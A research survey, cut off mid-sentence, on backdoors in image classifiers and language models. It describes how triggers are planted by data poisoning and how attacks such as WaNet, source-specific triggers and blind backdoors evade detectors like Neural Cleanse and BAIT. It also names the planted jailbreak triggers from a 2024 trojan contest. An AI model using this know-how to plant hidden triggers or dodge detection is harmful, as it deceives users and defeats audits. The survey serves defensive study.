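# What the arms race over image-classifier backdoor defenses predicted about language model defenses

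## Backdoors, their defenses, and what counts as a prediction

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behavior hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. In an image the trigger might be a small patch of pixels; in text it might be a rare word, a writing style or a topic. The first demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017 and targeted image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers then spent years building defenses for those classifiers, and attackers who knew the defenses broke most of them. Many defenses later proposed for language models began as image defenses, so the image record gives some grounds for guessing which of them would withstand attack.

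### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the scenario from which most later work starts. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays an outside trainer to do it. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the returned network if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A malicious trainer therefore has to pass this test while still controlling the network's answers on inputs the trainer chooses.

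Their first target was a small network for classifying handwritten digits. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, brightens one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where every genuine image is dark, and attaches a false label, such as 1 for an image of a 7. Training then runs as usual on the originals and the altered copies. Because the user fixed the architecture, the network has no separate component for the trigger and learns the extra rule in its ordinary weights. Gu and colleagues could see part of the result in a few first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

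Two measurements tell whether such an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a classifier f, a target class t and an operation T that adds the trigger to an input x,

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ].

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves out test images that already belong to the target class t, which would count as successful attacks even if the trigger did nothing.

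On the digits, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. They then tested photographs of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

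The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the digit experiment, 10% was enough. Later attackers needed far less. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition, with black-framed glasses as the trigger, that reached an ASR above 90% at a poisoning rate of about one in 10,000. *BadNets* uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples, so anyone who looks through the data will find stop signs labeled as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only examples whose labels stay correct. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, but they suit the common situation where someone else labels the data.

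A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, a small change to one input that makes an honestly trained model err. The attacker has to compute that change from the model, and it works for that input, whereas the owner of a backdoor chooses the trigger freely and can reuse it. A universal adversarial perturbation is harder to tell apart from a backdoor, because it is one pattern that makes a model err on most inputs, although nobody planted it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "ghost" backdoor and gives two differences: nobody can choose the pattern at will, and it usually succeeds much less often than a planted trigger. For a defender searching a suspect model for triggers, these are differences of degree, so clean models can raise false alarms.

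### Who attacks, and what the defender holds

The weakest attacker usually considered can only add or change some training examples, perhaps by leaving doctored images on the web for a data collector to pick up. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a defense designed for this attacker, who can set labels but cannot alter the training process or the finished model.

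An attacker who controls training can do all of that and can also change the training procedure. This adds considerable power, because training minimizes a loss function, a numerical score of the model's errors, and whoever writes that function can add a term that rewards the model for looking normal to a particular detector. An attacker can have this control without running the computers. Gao and colleagues count tampering with a shared software library as a route to a backdoor, and an attacker who does this may never see the victim's data or architecture.

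The remaining attacker edits the weights, the numbers that training produced, and passes the altered model on. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues let a user retrain their backdoored US sign network on Swedish signs. The backdoor survived, with accuracy at 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. They then multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that fired only for the trigger by 20 before handing the network over. After the same retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images, but also to 68.3% on clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack with a much smaller edit, which implants a working backdoor by flipping a single bit in a deployed model's memory.

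Defenders differ just as much in what they hold, and four resources matter most:

- The training data, including whatever the attacker put there. A user who downloads a finished model usually lacks it.
- Clean examples, meaning inputs with labels that the defender trusts. Chen and colleagues objected that some earlier proposals needed between 10,000 and 60,000 of them for handwritten digits, and 60,000 is the size of the whole standard training set.
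- The weights. With them the defender can also read the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes for an input. Without them the defender can only submit inputs and look at outputs.
- A reference model, a model of the same family that the defender knows to be clean. Some detectors need many more than one. A meta-classifier, which learns from clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart, takes thousands of specially trained models, as NIST notes.

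What the defender has determines where a defense can act. A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned examples, as activation clustering does, then remove them and retrain. This does nothing against an attacker who edited the weights after training. A defender with only the finished model can test it for a backdoor or try to repair it. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, works at this stage and requires the trained network and some correctly labeled samples, but not the original training data. Fine-Pruning is a repair method for the same stage. Finally, the defender can leave the model unchanged and screen each input at run time. Such a filter has to be fast, and its false alarms affect ordinary users.

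A repair succeeds if it brings the ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy about the same. A common score for detectors is ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks backdoored cases above clean ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

### Adaptive attacks

Each of these scores depends on whether the attacker knew about the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets its assumptions. If a detector looks for small triggers, the adaptive attacker uses a large one. In the older contest over adversarial examples, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) bypassed ten detectors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) circumvented six of nine defenses completely and a seventh partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini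 and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more, nearly all of which their own designers had tested against adaptive attacks.

Backdoor attackers have, if anything, more room to adapt than attackers who craft adversarial examples, who have to take the model as it is. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and the poisoning rate, and sometimes the training procedure, before the defender sees anything. But the defender has more time, and can inspect a model for weeks before anyone deploys it.

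### What changes with language models

Moving from images to text does not by itself change the attack much. Alongside their image experiments, Chen and colleagues poisoned a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labeled them negative, and the classifier learned to label any positive review negative if it had that signature. As in *BadNets*, the target is one of a short list of labels, and the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place.

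Large language models differ from that picture in several ways, described in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pessimistic survey of the field. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pixel values vary continuously, so a program can adjust an image step by step toward a desired result by following gradients, which show how each small change affects the output. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the same search on text is slower and often ends in gibberish. This affects defenders as well as attackers, because a defender who wants to reconstruct an unknown trigger has to run this kind of search. The range of possible triggers is also wider. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) catalogs attacks that use a misspelled word, a rare string such as "cf", a sentence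 structure, a mock-Shakespearean style, or a pattern spread over several turns of a conversation.

A language model's output is open-ended. With ten digit classes, a defender can check whether a backdoor leads to each one. A language model has no such list of classes, and the hidden behavior may be as loosely defined as spreading misinformation or giving harmful advice. Measuring the ASR also requires judgment, because a person or, often, another language model has to decide whether an answer counts as what the attacker wanted.

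Training also happens in stages. A developer first trains the model on a vast body of text, then fine-tunes it on curated data to make it helpful and harmless. An attacker can poison either stage, though Rando and colleagues point out that later training can overwrite earlier poisoning. The first-stage text covers much of the internet, with many near-copies and no clear boundaries between examples, so it is much harder to inspect than 8,612 traffic-sign photographs. A single training run can cost millions of dollars, so most defenders can't afford to train their own reference model.

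Some of these changes may favor the defender. A backdoored classifier gives a triggered stop sign a label that would be correct for other signs, whereas the behavior that attackers want from a language model is often bad in every context, and developers already train against it. Rando and colleagues describe this argument as it applies to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it normally refuses. A model that must never produce certain content seems to have a simpler task than one that must classify every picture correctly. They doubt that this helps much, because harmful content can take so many forms and a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For backdoors, the argument is at least a reason to expect that some image results will not carry over to language models.

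### What counts as a prediction

The people who built and broke the vision defenses made few explicit forecasts about language models. Wang and colleagues limited their work to classification in the vision domain, Guo and colleagues left language out to keep their survey manageable, and Chen and colleagues called their film-review test an initial exploration. Gao and colleagues came closest to a forecast in 2020, when they judged that defense was far behind attack, as they thought it always tends to be in such contests.

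In the research on image classifiers, particular kinds of defense kept failing for particular reasons. Such a pattern counts as a prediction about language models if we can state it without mentioning images and if it could have proved false for text.

Both conditions exclude many claims. "The trigger is a small patch of pixels" applies only to images. It could be restated as "a backdoored model needs an unusually small change of input to give the attacker's output", which is a candidate, but someone would have to define a small change to a sentence. "Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor" doesn't mention images, but it could hardly have turned out false, since a backdoor by definition does not activate on clean inputs. "Somebody will break every defense sooner or later" also fails, because there is no date by which it would be proven false.

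One example of a prediction is that if a defense relies on poisoned examples forming a distinct group in the model's activations, an attacker who knows this can plant a backdoor whose poisoned examples form no such group. This claim doesn't refer to pixels, so it can be applied to language models. It could also have been wrong about them, because their much larger networks might have kept some trace of the poisoning that no attacker could suppress.

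Anyone who now picks out regularities in the image research already knows much of what happened with language models, and can favor the regularities that look prescient. Specifying the type of attacker and the defender's resources in each regularity partly guards against this hindsight. If an attacker who controlled training defeated an image defense, that is evidence about language models from untrusted suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about a developer who trains in-house and worries that a stranger has slipped a few documents into the web data.

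## Reverse-engineering triggers in image classifiers

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that forces a suspect behavior, in the hope of recovering a planted trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) was the first method that could tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one this way, and most later inversion methods are variations on it. Attackers have tested their attacks against it ever since. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pretrained image networks, includes such a test.

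Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that moving an input into the attacker's class takes a smaller change than moving it into any other class. Wang and colleagues expected this to hold outside vision too, provided someone found a way to measure how vulnerable a class is. For images, their measure was roughly the number of pixels that have to change.

### The search and the comparison

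For a given class t, the search adjusts two things at once: a pattern Δ, which is an image-sized grid of colors, and a mask m, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1 the pattern covers the pixel completely, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. Gradient descent then changes m and Δ so as to minimize, over the defender's clean images,

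ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The loss ℓ is low when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The penalty ‖m‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, that is the number of covered pixels. The weight λ balances the loss against the penalty, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to t. The result is approximately the smallest patch that makes the network classify nearly every image as t.

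The search runs once for each class, so a network with ten classes gives ten norms. If an attacker planted a trigger for one class, the smallest working pattern for that class can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger works. For the other classes, the pattern has to override the features that identify each image's true class, which normally takes many more pixels.

To decide whether a norm is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues compare it with the median of all the norms. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the norms' distances from their median. One extreme value hardly moves the MAD, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is

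index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. A class counts as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

In an invented example, ten classes have norms of 20, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 93.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 73.5, so the MAD is 7.5. The class with norm 20 has an index of 73.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 6.6, and the defender rejects the model. If the attacker had used a larger trigger with a norm of 78, the median and the MAD would not change, but the index would fall to 15.5 / 11.1, or about 1.4. The model would pass, even though the infected class would still have the smallest norm. With these numbers, the defender would miss any trigger with a norm above about 71 pixels.

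Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. For the white squares, the recovered pattern was in the right place and somewhat smaller than the original. For the other two networks, it was elsewhere in the image and covered the equivalent of 311 and 574 pixels, compared with about 3,500 for the planted triggers. The search returns the smallest pattern it can find that activates the backdoor, which may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

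### How attackers got past it

The method depends on four assumptions about the backdoor:

- The trigger is small.
- It is one fixed pattern, laid over the image.
- It works on images of every class.
- It leads to one class, or at most to a few.

Wang and colleagues knew about most of these limits and tested several of them. On a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, they enlarged the white square and found that the index dropped below 2 once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, about a fifth of the area. The limit depends on how many pixels a trigger for an uninfected class needs. In a network that recognizes 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse still caught triggers covering 39% of the image, but for handwritten digits the limit was 18%.

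They noted that people spot large triggers more easily, but that someone might find a way to make a large one inconspicuous. The L1 norm of a mask is a poor measure of visibility. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, give the example of natural-looking reflections, which barely change how the picture looks but have a large L1 norm. They also measured how well networks can be repaired by retraining them to ignore the recovered patterns. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. After repair, an ordinary patch still worked on 10–13% of images, while a trigger blended faintly into the picture still worked on 72–84%.

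Making a trigger hard to see is not enough to hide it from Neural Cleanse, however. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) tried three kinds of optimized noise as triggers on traffic signs. When the trigger worked on images from every class, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in all three cases, though in two of them it also flagged a class that was not the target. The likely reason, as with the face-recognition networks, is that a network may respond to much less than the full trigger, and the search needs to find only that part.

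Other attackers stopped using a fixed pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image. During training, a tenth of the images carry their own trigger and the attacker's label. Another tenth carry a trigger drawn for a different image and keep their correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore triggers made for other images. The ASR was 99.3–99.8% on three datasets, and the networks correctly classified 88–97% of images that carried another image's trigger. No single small pattern activates the backdoor on every image, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the three networks.

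Nguyen and Tran's next trigger, in *WaNet* (2021), bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, as if the photograph were printed on rubber. The warp is the same every time. Forty people who had learned about the attack misjudged 28% of a mix of clean and warped images, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier triggers. But the first networks trained this way failed Neural Cleanse's test. It recovered a few scattered points, because the networks had learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which a fifth of the training images get a slightly different random warp and keep their correct labels. The networks then passed on all four datasets, with an ASR of about 99–100%. On two of the datasets, their anomaly index was lower than a clean network's.

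The failed version shows that an unusual trigger does not protect the attacker if the network learns a small shortcut to it during training, so the attacker has to train the network not to use that shortcut. In both of these attacks, Nguyen and Tran controlled the whole training process. Lukas and Kerschbaum later limited a WaNet attacker to 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, and the attack success rate was 29%.

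An attacker needs far less power to break the assumption that a trigger works from every class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who can only contribute training data. The attacker adds triggered images from one source class with the target label, as usual, but also adds triggered images from some other classes with their correct labels. The network learns to respond to the trigger only in images from the source class. With 2.1% of the training data altered, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and on 12.1% of the others. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images from every class, which the planted trigger no longer does. Tang and colleagues concluded that Neural Cleanse fails against this attack, as do some defenses that inspect activations or filter inputs at run time.

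In the experiments with invisible triggers on traffic signs, one backdoor made the network classify only class 4 images as class 7, and it worked 94–97% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 or 2 and never class 7, so a defender would have known that something was wrong but repaired the wrong classes. Even that warning may have been luck, since the original Neural Cleanse code flagged two classes that were not targets along with the true target when run on a network with an ordinary square trigger.

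Wang and colleagues had foreseen source-specific triggers and proposed searching every pair of source and target classes. This worked in the one case they tried, a single pair of handwritten digits, but the search takes longer as the number of classes grows. Their original search over 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and at the same speed a search over all pairs would take about nine months. They suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme to shorten this but left its evaluation to future work.

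The remaining assumption is in the comparison between classes, because an outlier test needs a majority of normal values. If five classes of ten are infected and the norms are 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110, the median is 61.5 and the MAD 38, and no class has an index above 1. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes or more than 3 of the 10 handwritten-digit classes were infected. They had assumed that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors for fear of being noticed, but planting more makes this test less likely to detect them. The invisible-trigger experiments planted a separate trigger for each of the 43 classes. The highest index was between 1.22 and 1.80, so Neural Cleanse flagged nothing, while the triggers worked 91–99.8% of the time.

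In the all-to-all variant, one trigger moves every image to the next class in the list. No single class receives all the images, so the attack also breaks the assumption about sources. WaNet networks trained this way also passed, with attack success rates between 79% and 98%. On CIFAR-10, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 0.81 with one target and 1.65 with several. Its clean network scored 1.32, so the network with the one-target backdoor looked less suspicious than the clean one.

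Defenders can still weaken backdoors that target many classes. Even when all 43 classes were infected, the search recovered the correct triggers, and only the comparison between classes failed. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained the network on the patterns recovered for every class, without first identifying the infected ones, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

No such remedy exists if the search itself goes wrong. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) presents an attack that satisfies all four assumptions, in which a small fixed pixel pattern makes a network classify any photograph as a hen. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss during training, so that it runs the Neural Cleanse search on the unfinished network and then trains the network to give the correct label to images that carry the pattern found. The backdoor worked 99.94% of the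 time, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.9%. When a defender then ran Neural Cleanse, it returned a larger mask than it did for a clean network. The planted pattern is still a small solution to the optimization problem, but gradient descent no longer finds it. The guarantee that the norm can't exceed the size of the trigger applies to the true minimum, but the defender has only the mask that the search returns.

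An attacker can also build the backdoor into the network's architecture, without changing the training data or the loss. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse did not find the real trigger for any of the target classes tested.

### Patterns that nobody planted

All of these attacks make the defender miss a backdoor. Defenders can also flag a clean model by mistake, mainly because of universal adversarial perturbations. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that the search for such a perturbation minimizes the same loss as Neural Cleanse, so the search finds a working pattern for every class of every network, backdoored or not. In clean CIFAR-10 networks, the pattern for the class "airplane" looks roughly like an airplane.

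*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* makes the same observation. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest adversarial patch and relies on the unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean networks and small in backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues mention universal perturbations but set them aside as attacks on clean models. But a detector has to clear clean models as well as catch backdoored ones, and whether it clears them depends on how similar in size these naturally occurring perturbations are.

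The norms of uninfected classes are not always even. In the backdoored network for 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one. That is close to what chance alone would give, since about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, or 29 classes out of 1,283. The 95% confidence usually quoted for the threshold of 2 applies to one class at a time, although later papers often apply it to the whole model. If the norms of a clean network varied normally and independently, a network with ten classes would raise a false alarm about one time in five, and a network with 43 classes would do so more than half the time. These rates are a rough guide at most, because real norms don't follow a normal distribution so neatly and the clean networks that Wang and colleagues tested all passed.

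Later tests by other researchers were less favorable. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, looked for failures without using any adaptive attack. Their triggers were plain white shapes covering 3.5% of the image, well within the method's stated range. They tested four large network designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse separated the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both networks in two combinations and neither in the other five. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) also found the method unstable, with some false alarms, when the trigger's size, shape or pattern varied.

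Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks work with more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Lukas and Kerschbaum's explanation, which covers both kinds of error, is that many natural patterns already satisfy the objective perfectly, so the search often settles on one of them instead of the planted trigger. The two explanations are compatible, but neither has decisive evidence.

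Qiu and colleagues also proved that the index cannot detect a backdoor in a network with only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, and Neural Cleanse classifies every such network as clean. Even so, Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

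### Later inversion methods

Some later methods still compared trigger sizes but searched more widely. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) makes the comparison for every pair of classes, as Wang and colleagues had proposed, and searches for faint changes to the whole image as well as for patches. This detected every backdoored pair under all the attacks tried, except for an all-to-all version of BadNets and both versions of WaNet. In the WaNet networks, clean pairs of classes also had small triggers, so size did not distinguish the backdoored pairs. The threshold in these experiments was 7, not 2, which suggests that a defender can't reuse one inversion method's threshold for another.

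*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* attributes such misses to earlier methods constraining the trigger only in input space, for example by limiting its size in pixels, and assuming it is a static pattern. A trigger such as a change of artistic style cannot be described compactly in pixels, although the network may represent it simply in its internal features.

Lukas and Kerschbaum compared the suspect network with a repaired copy of itself instead of comparing classes. The defender first retrains a copy on a small set of trusted images, in a way that should disable a backdoor while changing the weights as little as possible. The defender then searches for a pattern that sends images to class t in the original network but leaves their classification correct in the repaired copy. The anomaly score is the difference between the pattern's success rates in the two networks.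 A planted trigger should fool only the original, whereas a universal perturbation should fool both, since they are nearly identical, and so cancel out in the score.

Lukas and Kerschbaum call this calibrated trigger inversion. On CIFAR-10 it improved on Neural Cleanse but remained weak, with a ROC-AUC of 0.65–0.76 across six attacks. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the ROC-AUC was 0.95–1.00 for four of the six, including blended triggers and reflections. It was only 0.63 for WaNet, whose backdoor worked just 20% of the time, and 0.55 for an attack whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. The repaired copy presumably responds to that trigger too, so it cancels out with the natural ones. The ImageNet figures come from very few networks because training them takes a lot of compute.

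Poisoning fewer images makes a backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove by retraining. With 5 poisoned images, a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 69% and was almost undetectable, with a ROC-AUC of 0.56. With 20, the success rate rose to 99% and the ROC-AUC to 0.80. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove.

They also concluded that backdoors in larger models trained on larger datasets are easier to detect, though harder to remove. Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse got worse as networks got deeper, but they added layers while keeping the small datasets and used the uncalibrated search, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Detection may get easier with more classes and images and harder with more depth, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

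Lukas and Kerschbaum then attacked their own defenses. An attacker who can only poison data can cut a trigger into eight pieces, put one piece on each poisoned image, and combine several at inference. This backdoor kept an ASR of at least 35% after repair, but the detector found it easily. An attacker who controls training can confine the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights, where the gentle repair does not remove it. This backdoor kept an ASR of at least 75% after repair, and the detector's ROC-AUC was at most 0.66. The tests did not include a source-specific trigger, which needs only poisoned data. A search for one pattern that works on images of every class would probably still miss such a trigger.

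## Searching for triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by refining a pattern of pixels in small steps, repeats the search for each class, and compares the results. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be changed in small steps, and its output can be any text, so there is no fixed set of classes to search through.

### Gradients for discrete tokens

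A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In Llama-2 7B, each embedding holds 4,096 numbers. The computation after this step is continuous, so gradients show how a small change to an embedding would affect the output. But almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a real token. A search may therefore find a point that forces the suspect behavior but that nobody can type, and the nearest real token may not have the same effect.

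One remedy is to search over mixtures of tokens. For each position in the trigger, the search keeps a score wᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives the model the weighted average of the embeddings eᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T),  e = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

Gradient descent can adjust the scores because they vary continuously. The temperature T controls how evenly the tokens mix. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the mixture is 73% the first and 27% the second at T = 1, and more than 99.99% the first at T = 0.1.

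Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), which Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2022, uses this temperature to turn mixtures into real tokens. It starts with a high temperature, which lets the search move freely, and lowers it step by step until the mixture has to settle on one token per position. If those tokens don't produce the suspect behavior, DBS raises the temperature again and resumes from there.

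PICCOLO, by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, also from 2022, searches over mixtures of whole words. Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, and a search that optimizes each piece separately can return pieces that don't form a word. PICCOLO avoids this by rewriting the model's input stage so that gradients reach a single set of weights over a dictionary of words. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest weights, so it doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly.

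Both methods were built for text classifiers, so the defender still had only a few classes to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) accept that such methods may work on models with few output classes, but find that they don't scale to language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens.

Another kind of search uses real tokens throughout. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an arbitrary suffix and uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each token. It then tries a batch of these replacements on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. GCG was designed to find jailbreaks, but defenders also use it to look for backdoors.

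### Replacing the list of targets

Without a list of classes, the defender can't run a separate search for every possible output. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the defender can run 43 searches, and one is certain to target the attacker's class. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token outputs. The defender also can't compare results across classes, which Neural Cleanse needs to do to decide whether a pattern is suspiciously small.

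A defender could try to optimize the trigger and the target text together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the objective then oscillates so severely that the search recovers neither reliably. This instability partly motivated BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues presented in 2025. BAIT searches for the attacker's output and ignores the trigger.

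BAIT relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model that has learned to write a fixed text after a trigger has also learned which token follows which in that text. If someone supplies the first token, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT goes through the vocabulary and appends each token in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. The continuations differ from prompt to prompt after most tokens, but they should all be the same after the first token of the attacker's text.

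A short warm-up stage discards most tokens. BAIT then extends the remaining ones into complete texts and computes a Q-Score for each. For a candidate text y₁, …, yₙ, this is the average, over prompts x and over the positions after the first, of

p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

which is the probability that the model gives to the next token once the earlier ones are in place. A high score means that the model continues the text almost regardless of the prompt. In effect, BAIT uses the vocabulary as its list of targets. That list is long, but the defender can get through it.

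BAIT requires a fixed target text. If a backdoor made a model give bad medical advice in different words each time, BAIT would have no single sequence to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even with a fixed target, BAIT often settled on another text that had a higher Q-Score than the attacker's target. It then needed a second language model to judge which of the recovered texts looked suspicious. In their tests on three families of backdoored models, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the models.

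Clean models can also produce predictable text, and they do so very often when writing code. Yan and colleagues ran BAIT on 111 code-writing models, 84 poisoned and 27 clean, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each poisoned model inserted one of three known security flaws, such as switching off certificate checks. On clean models, BAIT's false-alarm rate was 100% for two of the flaws and 11% for the third, an average of 70%. For example, after the token "month", a clean model may list the names of the months whatever the prompt, and BAIT mistakes the list for an attacker's text.

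BAIT also missed backdoors in code, because the same flaw can appear with different variable names and file names. Even when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token, it recovered the attacker's code in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models. Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and BAIT was not designed for code. But they chose thresholds that suited BAIT and stopped each scan after six hours, which prevented some late false alarms.

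CodeScan keeps the loop over first tokens but changes how the outputs are compared. It parses each piece of generated code into a syntax tree and replaces variable names and constants with placeholders, so that two versions of the same code look alike. If one structure dominates, a language model checks whether it contains the security flaw. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 11% and 11% on clean ones. Adding the same language-model check to BAIT eliminated its false alarms, but BAIT then detected only 17–30% of the poisoned models.

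Most of the reduction in false alarms thus comes from judging what the output means. An image detector has no equivalent, because "speed-limit sign" is the right answer for some images, whereas code that disables certificate checks is suspicious in almost any program. This requires the defender to name the flaw beforehand and supply prompts where it could occur. CodeScan again works from a list of targets, but the defender writes the list, and an attacker can choose a target that isn't on it.

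### Triggers and jailbreaks

A defender who specifies the behavior that a trigger would cause can search for the trigger by optimizing for that behavior. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this approach, a contest held alongside the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five Llama-2 7B models to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each. Adding a model's trigger to the end of any harmful request would make the model answer it.

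The attack poisoned the human feedback used in safety training, in which annotators pick the better of two answers. The simulated attacker was an annotator who added the trigger to harmful prompts and picked the harmful answer. The organizers poisoned 25% of the data to make sure the backdoors were strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. For each model, contestants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model, trained on the same data without the poison, scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

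The organizers received 12 valid entries. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except for the exclamation mark. The planted triggers had a total score of −37.7 across the five models (lower is better), compared with 12.0 for no suffix. The winning team, TML, scored −33.4, Mitka −29.7, and the third-placed team −20.4. The last-placed entry scored slightly worse than no suffix.

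The top two entries relied on the same shortcut. All five models came from the same base model, and training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens more than most others because those tokens appeared so often in the poisoned data. TML therefore measured, for each token i and each pair of models r and s, the distance between its two embeddings:

‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖₂

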